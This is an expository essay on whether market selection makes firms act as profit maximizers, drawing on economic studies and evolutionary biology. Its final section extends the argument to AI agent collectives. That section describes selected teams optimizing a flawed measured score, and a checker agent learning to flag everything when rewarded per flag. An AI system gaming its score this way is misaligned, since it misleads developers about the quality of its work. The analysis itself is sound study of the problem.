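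A firm's share here is its share of the industry's workers, and the averages are over the two years. The first sum is the improvement inside firms. The second is the effect of workers moving between firms, which economists treat as a measure of selection.

Suppose two workshops each have ten workers. One makes 10 desks per worker a month and the other makes 6, so the average is 8. A year later the weaker workshop has improved to 7 desks per worker and one of its workers has moved to the better workshop. The average is now 8.65. Of the 0.65 increase, 0.475 comes from improvement inside the weaker workshop and 0.175, or 27 percent, comes from the worker's move.

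Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, made this calculation for 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, mostly for 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, movement between firms accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from firms improving their own methods. Within the same industry, this share could differ greatly between countries. In textiles, it was 57 percent in France but negative in the other three countries.

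The data do not distinguish new or closed firms from firms with missing records, so these figures leave out entry and exit. If much of selection happens through exit, as the evidence on survival suggests, the figures understate it.

Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether a firm's productivity predicts its sales growth. Productivity explained 19 percent of the variation in growth in the median French industry, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Britain. Bottazzi and colleagues had earlier found only 3 to 5 percent for French and Italian manufacturers, but their method left out each firm's average productivity over the period.

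Even the larger figures probably exaggerate selection, because almost all of the explanatory power came from changes in productivity rather than its level. A firm whose productivity rose by 10 percent tended to grow about 2 percentage points faster that year, but a firm that had been well ahead of its rivals for years grew hardly any faster than they did. The replicator dynamic predicts the opposite, since it makes growth depend on how a firm compares with the average. Changes in demand may also account for part of the link between productivity changes and growth. If a desk maker receives more orders and fills them with the same staff, its sales and its measured output per worker both rise, but it did not grow because it became more efficient.

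The finding about levels is consistent with the standard theory. In the usual models of profit-maximizing firms, each firm has a best size that depends on its productivity. An efficient firm that has reached that size has no reason to grow until its productivity changes, so growth should follow changes in productivity, as it does in the data. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that better firms steadily take over an industry, but not against the idea that firms maximize profit.

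Selection can explain a small share of the variation in firms' growth and still matter in the long run. The growth rates of French firms in the same industry had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If half of them used a better rule that added 2 points a year, the rule would explain about 0.25 percent of the variation. Yet an advantage of that size can change an industry over a century or two, as the earlier arithmetic of slow selection showed, and seven years of data cannot rule out selection this slow.

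The evidence on profit fits Friedman's argument less well, since he expected successful firms to use their profits to expand. Bottazzi and colleagues found that efficient French and Italian firms earned persistently higher profits, but that efficiency and profit were both at most weakly related to growth. Among the American firms founded in 2004, profitability made almost no difference to growth. In a 2007 study of French manufacturers, Alex Coad found that higher profit rates led to slightly faster growth. Young Swedish firms in knowledge-intensive industries also grew faster after profitable years, but a cohort of new Spanish manufacturers did not. Economists therefore cannot assume that the more profitable of two surviving firms will grow faster.

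### A weaker response since 2000

The link between productivity and growth has also weakened. In the United States, jobs have been moving between businesses more slowly in recent decades. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that employment had become less responsive to changes in firms' productivity, so that firms hired less when it rose and cut fewer jobs when it fell. Job movement could also have slowed if changes in productivity had become more alike across firms, but they had become more varied. In a 2018 version of the paper, Decker and colleagues estimated that the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 was between half and two thirds of its 1990s peak.

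*Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar decline in 19 European countries. Changes in productivity also became more alike across firms, so weaker selection is only part of the explanation. In German data, Biondi and colleagues trace the weaker response mainly to changes in markups and in how much output depends on labor. The costs of hiring and firing mattered less.

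A firm with a high markup may expand less after cutting its costs because selling more would force it to lower its price. Expanding less can be the most profitable choice. So firms may be maximizing profit as well as they ever did while the market moves fewer workers to the best firms. The standard theory could then still predict their behavior, but selection would be a weaker reason to trust it.

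### Better methods that firms did not use

None of these studies can show whether a surviving firm could have earned more. A few researchers have tested this by finding a better method and checking whether firms used it.

*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues, reports an experiment on 17 Indian cotton weaving firms near Mumbai. The researchers paid a consulting firm to spend a month diagnosing problems in every plant. In the randomly chosen treatment plants, the consultants then spent four more months helping managers adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and keeping track of yarn. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 percent within a year, and the researchers estimated that profits rose by about $300,000 a year per plant. Within three years, the firms that received help had also opened more plants.

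These were established firms, and many of the practices had been routine in richer countries for decades. The owners had not heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms out of business, partly because better-managed rivals could not easily grow. Owners trusted only relatives with senior positions, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many men in the family could help run it.

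Nine years after the experiment began, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy. They still used considerably more of the practices than the control plants. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms but hardly at all to other firms in the study. Alchian had expected firms to copy successful rivals, but practices such as loom maintenance schedules are hard to see from outside the factory.

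The experiment is small and its setting is unusual, so the 17 percent may not apply elsewhere. But random assignment makes the experiment much better evidence than a comparison of well-run and badly run firms. It shows that these firms could have earned more with the looms and workers they already had.

Large companies in rich countries also pass up profit. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied 73 chains of supermarkets, drugstores and mass merchandisers. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers in some neighborhoods were much more sensitive to price than customers in others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain would have made $16 million more profit a year by setting the most profitable price in each store. Differences in average prices between chains were broadly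 what profit maximization predicts, so the as-if claim fits a chain's general price level but not its prices in individual stores.

The cost of working out better prices is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since $16 million would pay for a large team of analysts. People in the industry often mentioned managers' reluctance to change and the worry that customers would think varied prices unfair. If that worry is justified, uniform pricing may be more profitable than the estimate suggests, because the estimate does not include the customers a chain might lose by varying its prices.

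Professional American football offers a cleaner test because the aim is clear and the results are public. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick, either to score three points or to push its opponent back, or it can go for the remaining yards and lose possession on the spot if it fails. In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), David Romer used first-quarter plays from three National Football League seasons to estimate which choice gave the team the better chance of winning. His analysis favored going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. He estimated that better choices would win a team about one extra game every three seasons.

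Coaches may have been protecting their jobs, because a failed attempt looks like the coach's mistake, while a defeat after a conventional kick looks like bad luck. Alchian suggested that managers copy one another for a similar reason. Even if this motive explains the coaches' behavior, intense competition had not made their teams act as if they were maximizing their chance of winning.

Teams have since moved toward Romer's advice. For about a decade after his study, they went for it on about one in eight fourth downs, and by the early 2020s on about one in five. The increase sped up after the Philadelphia Eagles, who had been unusually aggressive on fourth down, won the championship for the 2017 season. Teams changed by hiring analysts and copying a winner, without any team having to go out of business. Copying was easy because anyone could watch the games, and the original study was public,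 yet the change still took more than ten years.

### Small errors are cheap

Economists who defend the standard theory reply that many departures from the best choice hardly matter, because profit changes very little near its maximum. The desk workshop illustrates this if its average weekly sales need not be a whole number of desks.

| Price | Desks per week | Weekly profit | Profit lost | Output lost |
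|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 4.0 | $100.00 | 0% | 0% |
| $71 | 3.9 | $99.90 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| $77 | 3.3 | $95.10 | 4.9% | 17.5% |
| $84 | 2.6 | $80.40 | 19.6% | 35% |

Pricing 10 percent too high costs the workshop less than 5 percent of its profit. The owner may never notice the loss, and competition would take a long time to drive the workshop out of business because of it.

This justifies the owner's choice but not the theory's assumption. The workshop that charges $77 makes almost as much money as a maximizer, yet it sells 17.5 percent fewer desks and needs correspondingly less labor. An economist who assumes maximization will be nearly right about its profit but quite wrong about its output and employment, which the theory is supposed to predict. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen similarly showed in 1985 that mistakes too small to matter to the people making them can have much larger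 effects on the economy. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out across an industry, but a shared custom, such as the same markup, pushes every firm in the same direction.

The reply also doesn't fit the Indian mills, where the gains were large. It fits the retail chains better, since the loss on any one product in any one store is small.

### Leaving prices to software

Pricing software could remove some of these errors because it can adjust every store's prices far more often than a manager can. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied its effects on German gas stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt shifts in a station's pricing, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

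Stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. This suggests that their owners were already setting roughly the right margin, or that the software was no better at finding it. Margins rose at stations with competitors, but in areas with two or three stations they rose only if every station adopted the software. The most likely explanation is that the programs learned not to undercut each other.

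So the software raised profits mainly by weakening competition. It moved the stations' joint behavior closer to what a single owner of all the stations would choose, and further from the competitive market in which Enke expected selection to work best. If such software spreads, higher profits will be even weaker evidence that a firm serves its customers well or keeps its costs low.

### Where selection is strong enough

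Selection is weaker in some markets than in others. Dosi and colleagues found it somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized manufacturers than among large ones. Among the American firms founded in 2004, it was stronger in services, in low-tech industries and in industries with many competitors. *Declining and diverging investment responsiveness to firm productivity*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, finds that investment follows productivity more closely in countries that are more open to trade, and less closely in concentrated markets and in industries where firms depend on outside finance.

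The as-if claim is therefore safest in an industry with many small competitors, easy entry and methods that rivals can see, when costs change enough to make the weaker firms lose money. If restaurant workers' wages double, an economist can be fairly confident that the restaurants that use the most labor per meal will be the most likely to close, but much less confident about how many jobs will be lost.

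The assumption that firms maximize profit is least safe for a single decision inside a large, profitable company. A supermarket chain can stay in business for decades while charging the wrong price for milk in half its stores, if the chain as a whole makes money. An economist trying to predict the price of milk in one store would do better to find out how the chain sets its prices than to calculate the most profitable price.

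## Does an as-if maximizer keep maximizing when conditions change?

Suppose a desk costs a workshop $40 to make, and the owner always adds 25 percent. The workshop charges $50, sells 100 desks a month and makes $1,000. Whether 25 percent is the best markup depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. By Robinson's formula, the most profitable markup on cost is

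1 / (e − 1)

so 25 percent is exactly right if e is 5.

A second workshop has the same costs and customers, but its owner estimates the elasticity every year and calculates the most profitable price, which is also $50. If more expensive wood raises the cost of making a desk to $48, both workshops raise the price to $60, because the most profitable markup does not depend on the cost. They earn the same profit before and after the change, so the market favors neither. An economist who studied only their prices would conclude that both were maximizing profit.

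Then a nearby furniture store closes. Customers have fewer other places to buy a desk, so the elasticity falls to 3 and the most profitable markup rises to 50 percent. The table is for the case where a desk again costs the workshop $40 and the workshop can still sell 100 desks at $50.

| Price | Desks sold, elasticity 5 | Profit, elasticity 5 | Desks sold, elasticity 3 | Profit, elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
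| $50 | 100 | $1,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $60 | 40 | $804 | 58 | $1,157 |

The second workshop raises its price to $60. The first keeps charging $50 and earns about 14 percent less profit than it could. Its owner may never find out, since sales and profit are the same as before. An economist who assumed both owners maximize profit would wrongly predict that the first workshop will sell 42 percent fewer desks.

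The tested range is the set of conditions under which selection has compared the candidates. Here it included changes in cost but not in elasticity. A fixed rule can match the best choice throughout that range, but only the second workshop has a way to find the best choice outside it.

### When calculating pays

If estimating the elasticity costs $20 a month, the second workshop makes $980 while the elasticity stays at 5, and slowly falls behind the first. Selection in a stable market therefore works against firms that can estimate elasticity, an ability they will need if the market changes.

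Calculating the price can earn back its cost if the elasticity keeps moving between 5 and 3. The profit from doing so should be compared with the profit from the best fixed price, which lies between $50 and $60.

| Share of years with elasticity 3 | Best single price | Average profit at that price | Extra profit from calculating, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50.50 | $1,001 | $15 |
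| 50% | $53.60 | $1,032 | $46 |
| 90% | $58.60 | $1,124 | $18 |

At $20 a month, calculating is worthwhile only in the middle row. Selection favors it when conditions vary often and when it costs less than the errors it prevents. When conditions rarely vary, the workshops that calculate slowly lose their share of capital. If the other workshops earn 10 percent a year on their capital and everyone reinvests all profits, that share would fall from half to about 45 percent over a century of constant elasticity.

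Economists have asked a similar question about people. Arthur Robson has proposed evolutionary scenarios to explain why humans can choose flexibly rather than always responding in a fixed way. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson ignores useful ideas from other evolutionary research, and that these ideas give a somewhat different picture of human behavior. One alternative to full flexibility is a set of simple rules, each suited to a familiar kind of problem. A workshop could likewise charge a 50 percent markup whenever it has a long waiting list. This rule would take almost no effort to follow, and would work for as long as waiting lists and low elasticity went together.

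### Prediction and explanation

In 1994, Debra Satz and John Ferejohn defended a version of the view that if two mechanisms produce the same behavior, it doesn't matter which one a firm has. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, summarizes them as arguing that rational-choice theory works best where scarcity and competition leave people little choice. Many combinations of beliefs and desires can lead a firm to maximize profit, so it could replace its managers and still behave the same way. For a similar reason, political parties are more predictable than individual voters. Satz and Ferejohn warn against using such cases to build a theory of human psychology.

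Their view explains why economists can predict both workshops' prices in the first market. It also gives a reason to expect trouble predicting them in the second, because a lower elasticity means weaker competition. Suppose each workshop pays $900 a month in rent. With an elasticity of 5, it can cover the rent only if it charges between about $46 and $56. With an elasticity of 3, any price from about $48 to $86 covers the rent, so economists can infer much less about a workshop's price from its survival.

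Winter thinks a good engineering approximation can be a poor theory, and he complains that economists dismiss evidence about what happens inside firms. He contrasts them with physicists, who gave up Newton's theory for Einstein's over an error of about 40 arc seconds a century in Mercury's orbit. The comparison is apt because the two theories make almost the same predictions for most of the motions astronomers had measured, but very different ones in more extreme conditions. Similarly, the two workshops charge the same price until the elasticity changes, but anyone could tell them apart before then by asking the owners how they set their prices.

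Philosophers have often read Friedman's essay as a statement of instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. *Milton Friedman's stance* (2009) disputes this, reading the essay in light of his historical research on money and describing his method as "causal realism". But even an economist who cares only about prediction needs to know about causes when conditions change, because two mechanisms that have always given the same results may then give different ones.

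The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson puts this in terms of a trait's ultimate cause, the selection that favored it, and its proximate cause, the physical mechanism that produces it. In *A tale of two classics*, Wilson (2012) gives the example that biologists can expect desert animals to be sandy-colored because the color makes them harder for predators and prey to see. The prediction holds for insects, snails, reptiles, birds and mammals, although the mechanism behind the color differs among them. Wilson thinks Friedman's as-if argument is sound up to this point, but it goes wrong if selection did not produce the trait or favored it for another reason. For example, an animal that seems bad at gathering food may be good at gathering it without getting eaten.

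A biologist who is right about what selection favored can still make a wrong prediction when conditions change. Snowshoe hares turn white for the winter in response to shorter days, not to snow. In most winters they look as if they are matching their coats to the ground, but in a winter without snow they are white against brown earth. A biologist who knows only that camouflage helps hares survive would expect them to stay brown that winter, while one who knows that day length triggers the change can predict that they will turn white.

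### Elster's demand for a mechanism

The philosopher Jon Elster criticized social scientists for explaining customs by their benefits without saying how the benefits keep the customs going. Émile Durkheim, for instance, explained religious rituals by the solidarity they create. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, calls this omission the problem of the empty black box. When biologists say that animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, natural selection provides the mechanism, but most such explanations in social science lack one. Pettit treats firms as an exception, because economists such as Alchian, Nelson and Winter can point to a market in which firms with profitable procedures survive.

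So the selection argument supplies the mechanism Elster demands, at least in outline. That mechanism explains why the 25 percent markup is common, but not how an owner chooses a price, which an economist needs to know when the elasticity falls.

Pettit's own proposal supports the as-if claim better. He argues that selection can explain why a practice is resilient, even if it explains neither how the practice began nor what sustains it from day to day. Golf clubs may have spread only because people enjoy golf. But if membership became much more expensive, many members would reconsider, notice how useful the club was for meeting business contacts, and stay. Pettit compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts don't touch the ball while it rolls straight, but they explain why it would stay on course if something knocked it.

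He thinks self-interest often works in the same way. People mostly follow custom, but certain signals prompt them to consider their own advantage, such as an unusual situation, one that has gone badly for them before, or the sight of others in their position doing better. This is a plausible account of many owners, so a firm with a fixed markup may be more adaptable than it looks.

Whether a firm adapts depends on the signals its owner receives. If the first workshop's markup drifts from 25 to 35 percent while the elasticity is 5, its profit falls and the owner has a reason to go back. If the elasticity drops to 3 while the markup stays at 25 percent, the workshop still earns $1,000. The only warning is that the second workshop now earns more, which an owner who cannot see a rival's accounts would miss. A mechanism that only corrects drift keeps the firm at its old markup, even if a different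 one would now be more profitable.

### Does natural selection maximize fitness?

Friedman's example of the leaves suggests that biologists had already established that selection produces maximizers. According to Vromen's *Allusions to Evolution* (2011), Friedman did not urge biologists to apply maximization to their field, but later Chicago economists, including Becker and Gordon Tullock, took his selection argument for granted and applied maximization to biology themselves.

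Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximizes fitness, roughly an organism's success in reproducing. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch reports that ecologists routinely assume it does, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. He separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims about whether each organism does the best it can. He also separates claims about where evolution stops from claims about its direction, which gives four possible claims.

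Sickle-cell anemia shows that selection can maximize a population's average fitness while leaving most individuals without the fittest combination of genes. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have the disease. Suppose that people with no copy have 80 percent as many children as those with one, and people with two copies have 20 percent as many. The population then settles where 64 percent of newborns have no copy, 32 percent have one and 4 percent have two. Average fitness is as high as it can be under these rules of inheritance, yet 68 percent of newborns lack the best combination. They cannot all have it, because when both parents have one copy, some children inherit none and some inherit two.

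Conversely, Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that in social dilemmas every individual may make the best choice available, given what the others do, while average fitness stays below its maximum. The two firms that each made $16 by producing 4 units were in this position, since each would have made $18 if both had produced 3.

In general, natural selection does not even tend to raise average fitness. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which average fitness falls. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 had seemed to rule this out. On the modern interpretation, the theorem is true but covers only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. Birch argues that selection often alters those effects by making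 some genes more common, so the theorem does not show that selection pushes fitness upward.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out the exact condition under which evolution maximizes anything at all. Let ρ be the fitness of a type with strategy X in environment E, where a positive ρ means that the type can increase. There must be a score ψ for each strategy and a score φ for each environment such that

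sign of ρ(X, E) = sign of [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

A single scale must rank all the strategies in every environment. The special case of Nelson and Winter's theory meets this condition. In that case, a workshop grows when the market price exceeds its cost per desk, so its score is minus its cost and the environment's score is the price. The workshop with the lowest cost wins whatever the price is.

Markups fail the condition if the elasticity can change. With an elasticity of 5 and a rent of $900, a workshop with a 25 percent markup can pay its rent and one with a 50 percent markup cannot. With an elasticity of 3 and a rent of $1,100, only the workshop with the 50 percent markup can pay. An economist can still say which markup is best in each market, but selection across both markets does not maximize any single score, because no score can rank the first markup both above and below the second.

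Some biologists defend maximization as a claim about the very long run. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, determined by genetic details, before it reaches a final stop. At the final stop, every organism does the best it can, given what the others do. A mutation might protect people against malaria without causing anemia, and the population would then leave its temporary stop. But as Birch notes, the biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect this progression only if selection on the trait stays the same while the population slowly moves between stops. A species that has just moved into a new habitat will probably be at a temporary stop.

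Birch concludes that biologists should look for the particular conditions under which selection maximizes fitness, then check whether a given trait evolved under them. Okasha and Paternotte similarly think that the success of research based on maximization can justify the assumption, even though general theorems do not. This is close to what Winter wants from a theory of the firm. Past success in an industry gives an economist good reason to trust the assumption there, but the reason weakens when the industry's conditions change.

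### When many parts count as one agent

Treating a firm as a maximizer also means treating its staff and departments as one agent. The same issue arises for organisms, which consist of many genes and cells. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha argues that biologists may think of an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single goal instead of working against each other. Most organisms come close, but some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs and can spread even if they harm the animal. To the extent that such genes shape its behavior, the animal has no single goal from which a biologist could predict what it will do.

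Firms have similar conflicts. Suppose the first workshop's sales manager earns a bonus on every desk and wants a low price, while its accountant wants a high margin. Years ago they settled on a 25 percent markup. While the elasticity is 5, the workshop behaves as if it had one goal, though neither of them is trying to maximize its profit. When the elasticity falls to 3, the accountant proposes $60, and the sales manager, who would lose 42 percent of the bonus, refuses. The outcome depends on which of them has more influence, so an economist who knows only the workshop's past prices cannot predict it.

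Good joint results in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence of unity of purpose, in a firm or in a collective of AI agents. The evidence is stronger if the parts' goals conflicted in some of those conditions. For example, a workshop's sales manager is more likely to accept lower sales for the sake of profit if the manager has already done so several times.

### What the delay costs

A defender of the as-if claim can reply that selection does not stop when the elasticity changes. Workshops that add 50 percent now earn more than the others, so they will grow until the industry charges the best price again. The reply is right if some workshops already use the higher markup and the new conditions last.

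But the recovery may be very slow. Suppose workshops with the best markup earn 11.6 percent a year on their capital, start with 1 percent of the industry's capital, and, like all the others, reinvest all their profits. The table shows how long they take to reach half of the industry's capital. The last column adds up the industry's losses over the whole recovery, with each year's loss measured as a share of the profit the industry could have made that year.

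| Profit lost under the old rule | Years until half the capital uses the best rule | Total loss, in years of attainable profit |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 630 | 44 |
| 14% | 320 | 44 |
| 50% | 86 | 43 |

The total loss hardly depends on the size of the mistake. A smaller mistake loses less money each year but takes proportionately longer to disappear, because market selection against it is weaker. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a similar pattern in genes in 1957. The total loss of fitness while one gene replaces another depends mainly on how rare the new gene is at the start, and very little on how strongly selection favors it.

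Owners who copy each other can recover much faster. If they all adopt the new markup within five years, the industry loses at most about 0.7 of a year's profit. But copying is a different process from the market's slow sorting of firms, and it depends on owners noticing that another firm is doing better and understanding why. Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, warns that some economists who invoke natural selection are relying on purposeful adaptation of this kind. The as-if reply is much stronger when it relies on copying, but it then requires evidence about how owners learn, which Friedman had hoped to do without.

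Bankruptcy can also speed up the adjustment if the change is severe enough for the old rule to lose money. The industry then needs other rules to switch to, and a long period of stable competition will have removed most of them. If half of the capital started with the 50 percent markup while the elasticity was 5, and the better rule earned 10 percent a year, only about half a percent of the capital would still use the 50 percent markup after 300 years.

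Conditions may change again before selection has much effect. If the elasticity returns to 5 after twenty years, the higher markup will have spread from 1 percent of the capital to only about 1.3 percent, and the workshops that kept the old markup will have missed nearly three years' worth of profit.

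## The same argument applied to collectives of AI agents

AI developers can now build something like a firm out of AI agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, gives each a role and coordinates with them through a message board. During training, the group receives one score for its joint result, and the developers do not estimate any single agent's contribution.

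The claim, which resembles Friedman's about firms, is that if developers train or choose a collective of AI agents by its joint result, the collective will act as a single optimizer for that result, even if none of its agents pursues it. An observer would then be able to predict the collective's actions, even in new situations, by assuming that it picks whatever best serves that result.

Let R(d, x) be the result that a collective with design d achieves on task x. A training run or an automated search over designs is a form of outer selection, and the most it can find is

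d* = the design, among those it tries, with the highest average R(d, x) over the tested tasks

A single optimizer would instead choose, on every task x,

a* = the action, among all those available, with the best result on x

The claim needs a step from d* to a*. Even perfect selection can pick only from the designs tried. The winning design may do badly on some tested tasks if it does well enough on the others, and its score does not directly measure its performance on tasks outside the tested range.

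### Markets and training runs

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) treats markets, AI training and natural selection as processes that determine which kinds of agent survive by selecting on results. Wentworth wants researchers to prove theorems about whether the surviving agents have goals, what form those goals take, and similar questions. His existing examples include the Kelly rule and the coherence theorems. The coherence theorems say that a strategy either amounts to maximizing expected utility or is strictly worse than some alternative, but Wentworth thinks their assumptions do not fit real agents well.

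A theorem about the best strategy also doesn't show whether selection will find it. In a follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth argues that selection can find an optimum only if the optimum is broad, meaning that similar designs also do fairly well. Selection also favors designs that tolerate small changes in the environment, because it works from a limited sample of conditions. Wentworth expects large systems that evolve in complex environments to actually have separate parts for goals and planning, rather than just behave as if they did, but presents this as an open problem.

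Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a firm as a fast planner subject to a slow external test. Managers rely on internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which change quickly but can be misleading. Bankruptcy is slow and expensive, but it eventually removes firms whose internal measures no longer track profit. This supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. Bankruptcy limits how far a firm's internal aims can drift from profit, but firms with many different aims can survive within that limit.

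### A planner, a coder and a checker

Suppose a team of three agents has 300 hours for a programming job. The planner splits the job into pieces, and the coder spends an hour writing each one. Twenty percent of the pieces contain a fault. The checker flags the pieces it suspects, and the coder spends another hour rewriting each flagged piece, which removes any fault. The client pays $1 for each sound piece and deducts $3 for each faulty one. The developer tries four versions of the checker.

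| Checker | Faulty pieces flagged | Sound pieces flagged | Flags raised | Pieces delivered | Faulty pieces delivered | Team earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 300 | 60 | $60 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 50 | 250 | 10 | $210 |
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 100 | 200 | 4 | $184 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 150 | 150 | 0 | $150 |

If the developer scores the checker on how many faults it reports, the version that flags everything beats the others, and the coder spends half its time rewriting pieces that were mostly sound. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites a 1975 article by Kerr on this problem in human organizations, which often reward one behavior while hoping for another.

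If the developer instead keeps the team that earns the most, the team with the moderate checker survives. This team looks purposeful because it accepts a few faults to finish more work, as if someone had weighed the cost of a fault against the cost of a delay. But none of the agents weighs these costs. The planner splits jobs, the coder writes code, and the checker applies a fixed standard. The developer did not have to weigh them either, because it was enough to try four checkers and keep the team that earned the most.

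Now suppose a new client deducts $30 for each faulty piece. The team with the moderate checker loses $60, while one whose checker flagged everything would still earn $150, so a single optimizer would have switched to flagging everything.

The developer could select for switching by testing teams on both kinds of client. If half the jobs come from each, the best fixed checker flags everything and earns an average of $150. A checker that reads the client's terms and picks the better standard for each job earns $180. Wentworth argues more generally that when the best choice depends on information that becomes available only on the job, selection favors systems that do some of the choosing themselves.

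But a checker that reads the terms and chooses a standard to suit them is pursuing part of the team's goal. More varied tests therefore make the whole team more likely to act as an optimizer, but less likely to do so without any agent pursuing the result.

### Copying a whole team

Branwen asks why the best company of fifty years ago hasn't filled the economy with copies of itself. Companies vary, and the market eliminates some of them, but they are made up of people and cannot copy themselves. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful.

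Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that AI firms will not have this limit because a company could copy its best engineer or a whole successful team with all their skills. Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, treat how firms would adapt, compete and evolve as open research questions.

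Copying AI agents exactly would satisfy one of Winter's conditions, that successful rules persist. It would also keep together practices that work only in combination, because a developer who copies a team of agents gets both the planner and the checker that suits it.

Copying removes the variety that Alchian relied on. A thousand copies of one team will all have the same weaknesses, so selection has no differences to act on until the developer changes some of the copies.

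Copies can also succeed or fail together. *Alignment by Socialization* considers a population of copies that all face the same decision. A copy that always takes the action that serves its task receives a reward 80 percent of the time. A copy that takes that action with a probability of 80 percent, and the alternative otherwise, receives a reward only 68 percent of the time. The mixture can still be better for the population because the copies are less likely to all fail at once.

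Suppose that only one of the two actions is rewarded in any round, the same one for every copy, and that each rewarded copy becomes two while the others disappear. A population that always takes the task action has an 11 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. A large mixed population grows by a factor of 1.6 in most rounds and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the rest, for typical growth of about 21 percent a round. As with the Kelly rule, the strategy that survives is not the one with the highest expected reward. A developer can avoid selecting the wrong design in this way by averaging each design's results over many rounds before dropping any.

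Patel also argues that copying would end conflicts of interest among employees, because copies of a single manager could do all the supervising. This assumes that the copies keep the same aim in different jobs. If the company trains one copy as a checker and rewards it for each problem it flags, that copy will probably learn to flag everything. Patel expects a worse conflict between shareholders, who would know no more about the firm than they do now, and AI managers with almost complete knowledge of it.

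### Trying many designs quickly

A market can take centuries to spread the better of two profitable rules, but a developer need not wait for good teams of AI agents to outgrow bad ones. Suppose one team design completes 62 percent of its tasks and another completes 60 percent. Once each has tried about 4,800 tasks, the expected gap between their completion rates is twice its standard error, so the developer can usually tell which design is better. If each task takes an hour and 1,000 run at a time, the comparison takes about ten hours.

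Fast testing also creates more chances for a design to win by luck. If a developer tests 1,000 designs on 100 tasks each, and every design completes 60 percent of tasks in the long run, the top scorer will probably complete about 75. Like the gamblers who were far ahead in Borel's game, it has no advantage in the next round. The developer can easily discover this by giving the winner new tasks, whereas no one can rerun a decade of a market to find out which firms were lucky.

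Speed also helps with path dependence, but only up to a point. If a team's design involves ten yes-or-no choices, a developer might test all 1,024 versions. With fifty such choices there are more than a quadrillion, so the developer has to start from some version and try to improve it. The search can then get stuck, as the workshop with a low price and basic service did.

### Choosing the score

All four teams in the example make money, so all four would pass Alchian's test, but a developer can choose to keep only the best. A developer can also remove the advantage of spite by scoring each team on its own results. The advantage returns if the developer ranks teams against each other in a setting where they can harm each other.

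However, the developer may leave something important out of the score. Suppose the tests in the programming example reveal only one in ten of the faults that a team delivers, and the developer counts every other piece as sound. The team whose checker flags nothing then appears to earn $276, compared with $246 for the team with the moderate checker. Selection keeps the first team, which really earns $60. If the surviving team acts as an optimizer at all, it optimizes the measured score.

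Branwen calls tests such as bankruptcy "uncheatable", but this overstates how reliable market tests are. The German gas stations with pricing software became more profitable mainly because competition weakened. Still, customers can stop paying when they find a fault, while a developer who relies on the same incomplete tests will keep making the same mistake.

### Training every part

A market keeps or drops whole firms, including both their good and bad parts. Branwen describes this as an information problem, because bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no result for billions of decisions, and nobody can tell from it which of them were good.

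Gradient training can begin with equally little information and make better use of it. It adjusts an agent's numerical settings, called weights, so that decisions that preceded a good result become more likely. Branwen borrows an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a program to play the video game Pong. If the program plays 100 games, makes 200 decisions in each and wins 12, training makes all 2,400 decisions from the winning games more likely and the other 17,600 less likely, even though many of those were good. The program still improves over thousands of games because good decisions occur more often in wins than in losses. In a 2017 comparison that Branwen cites, more refined versions of this method needed between a third and a tenth as much experience as an evolutionary search, and the advantage was larger on harder problems.

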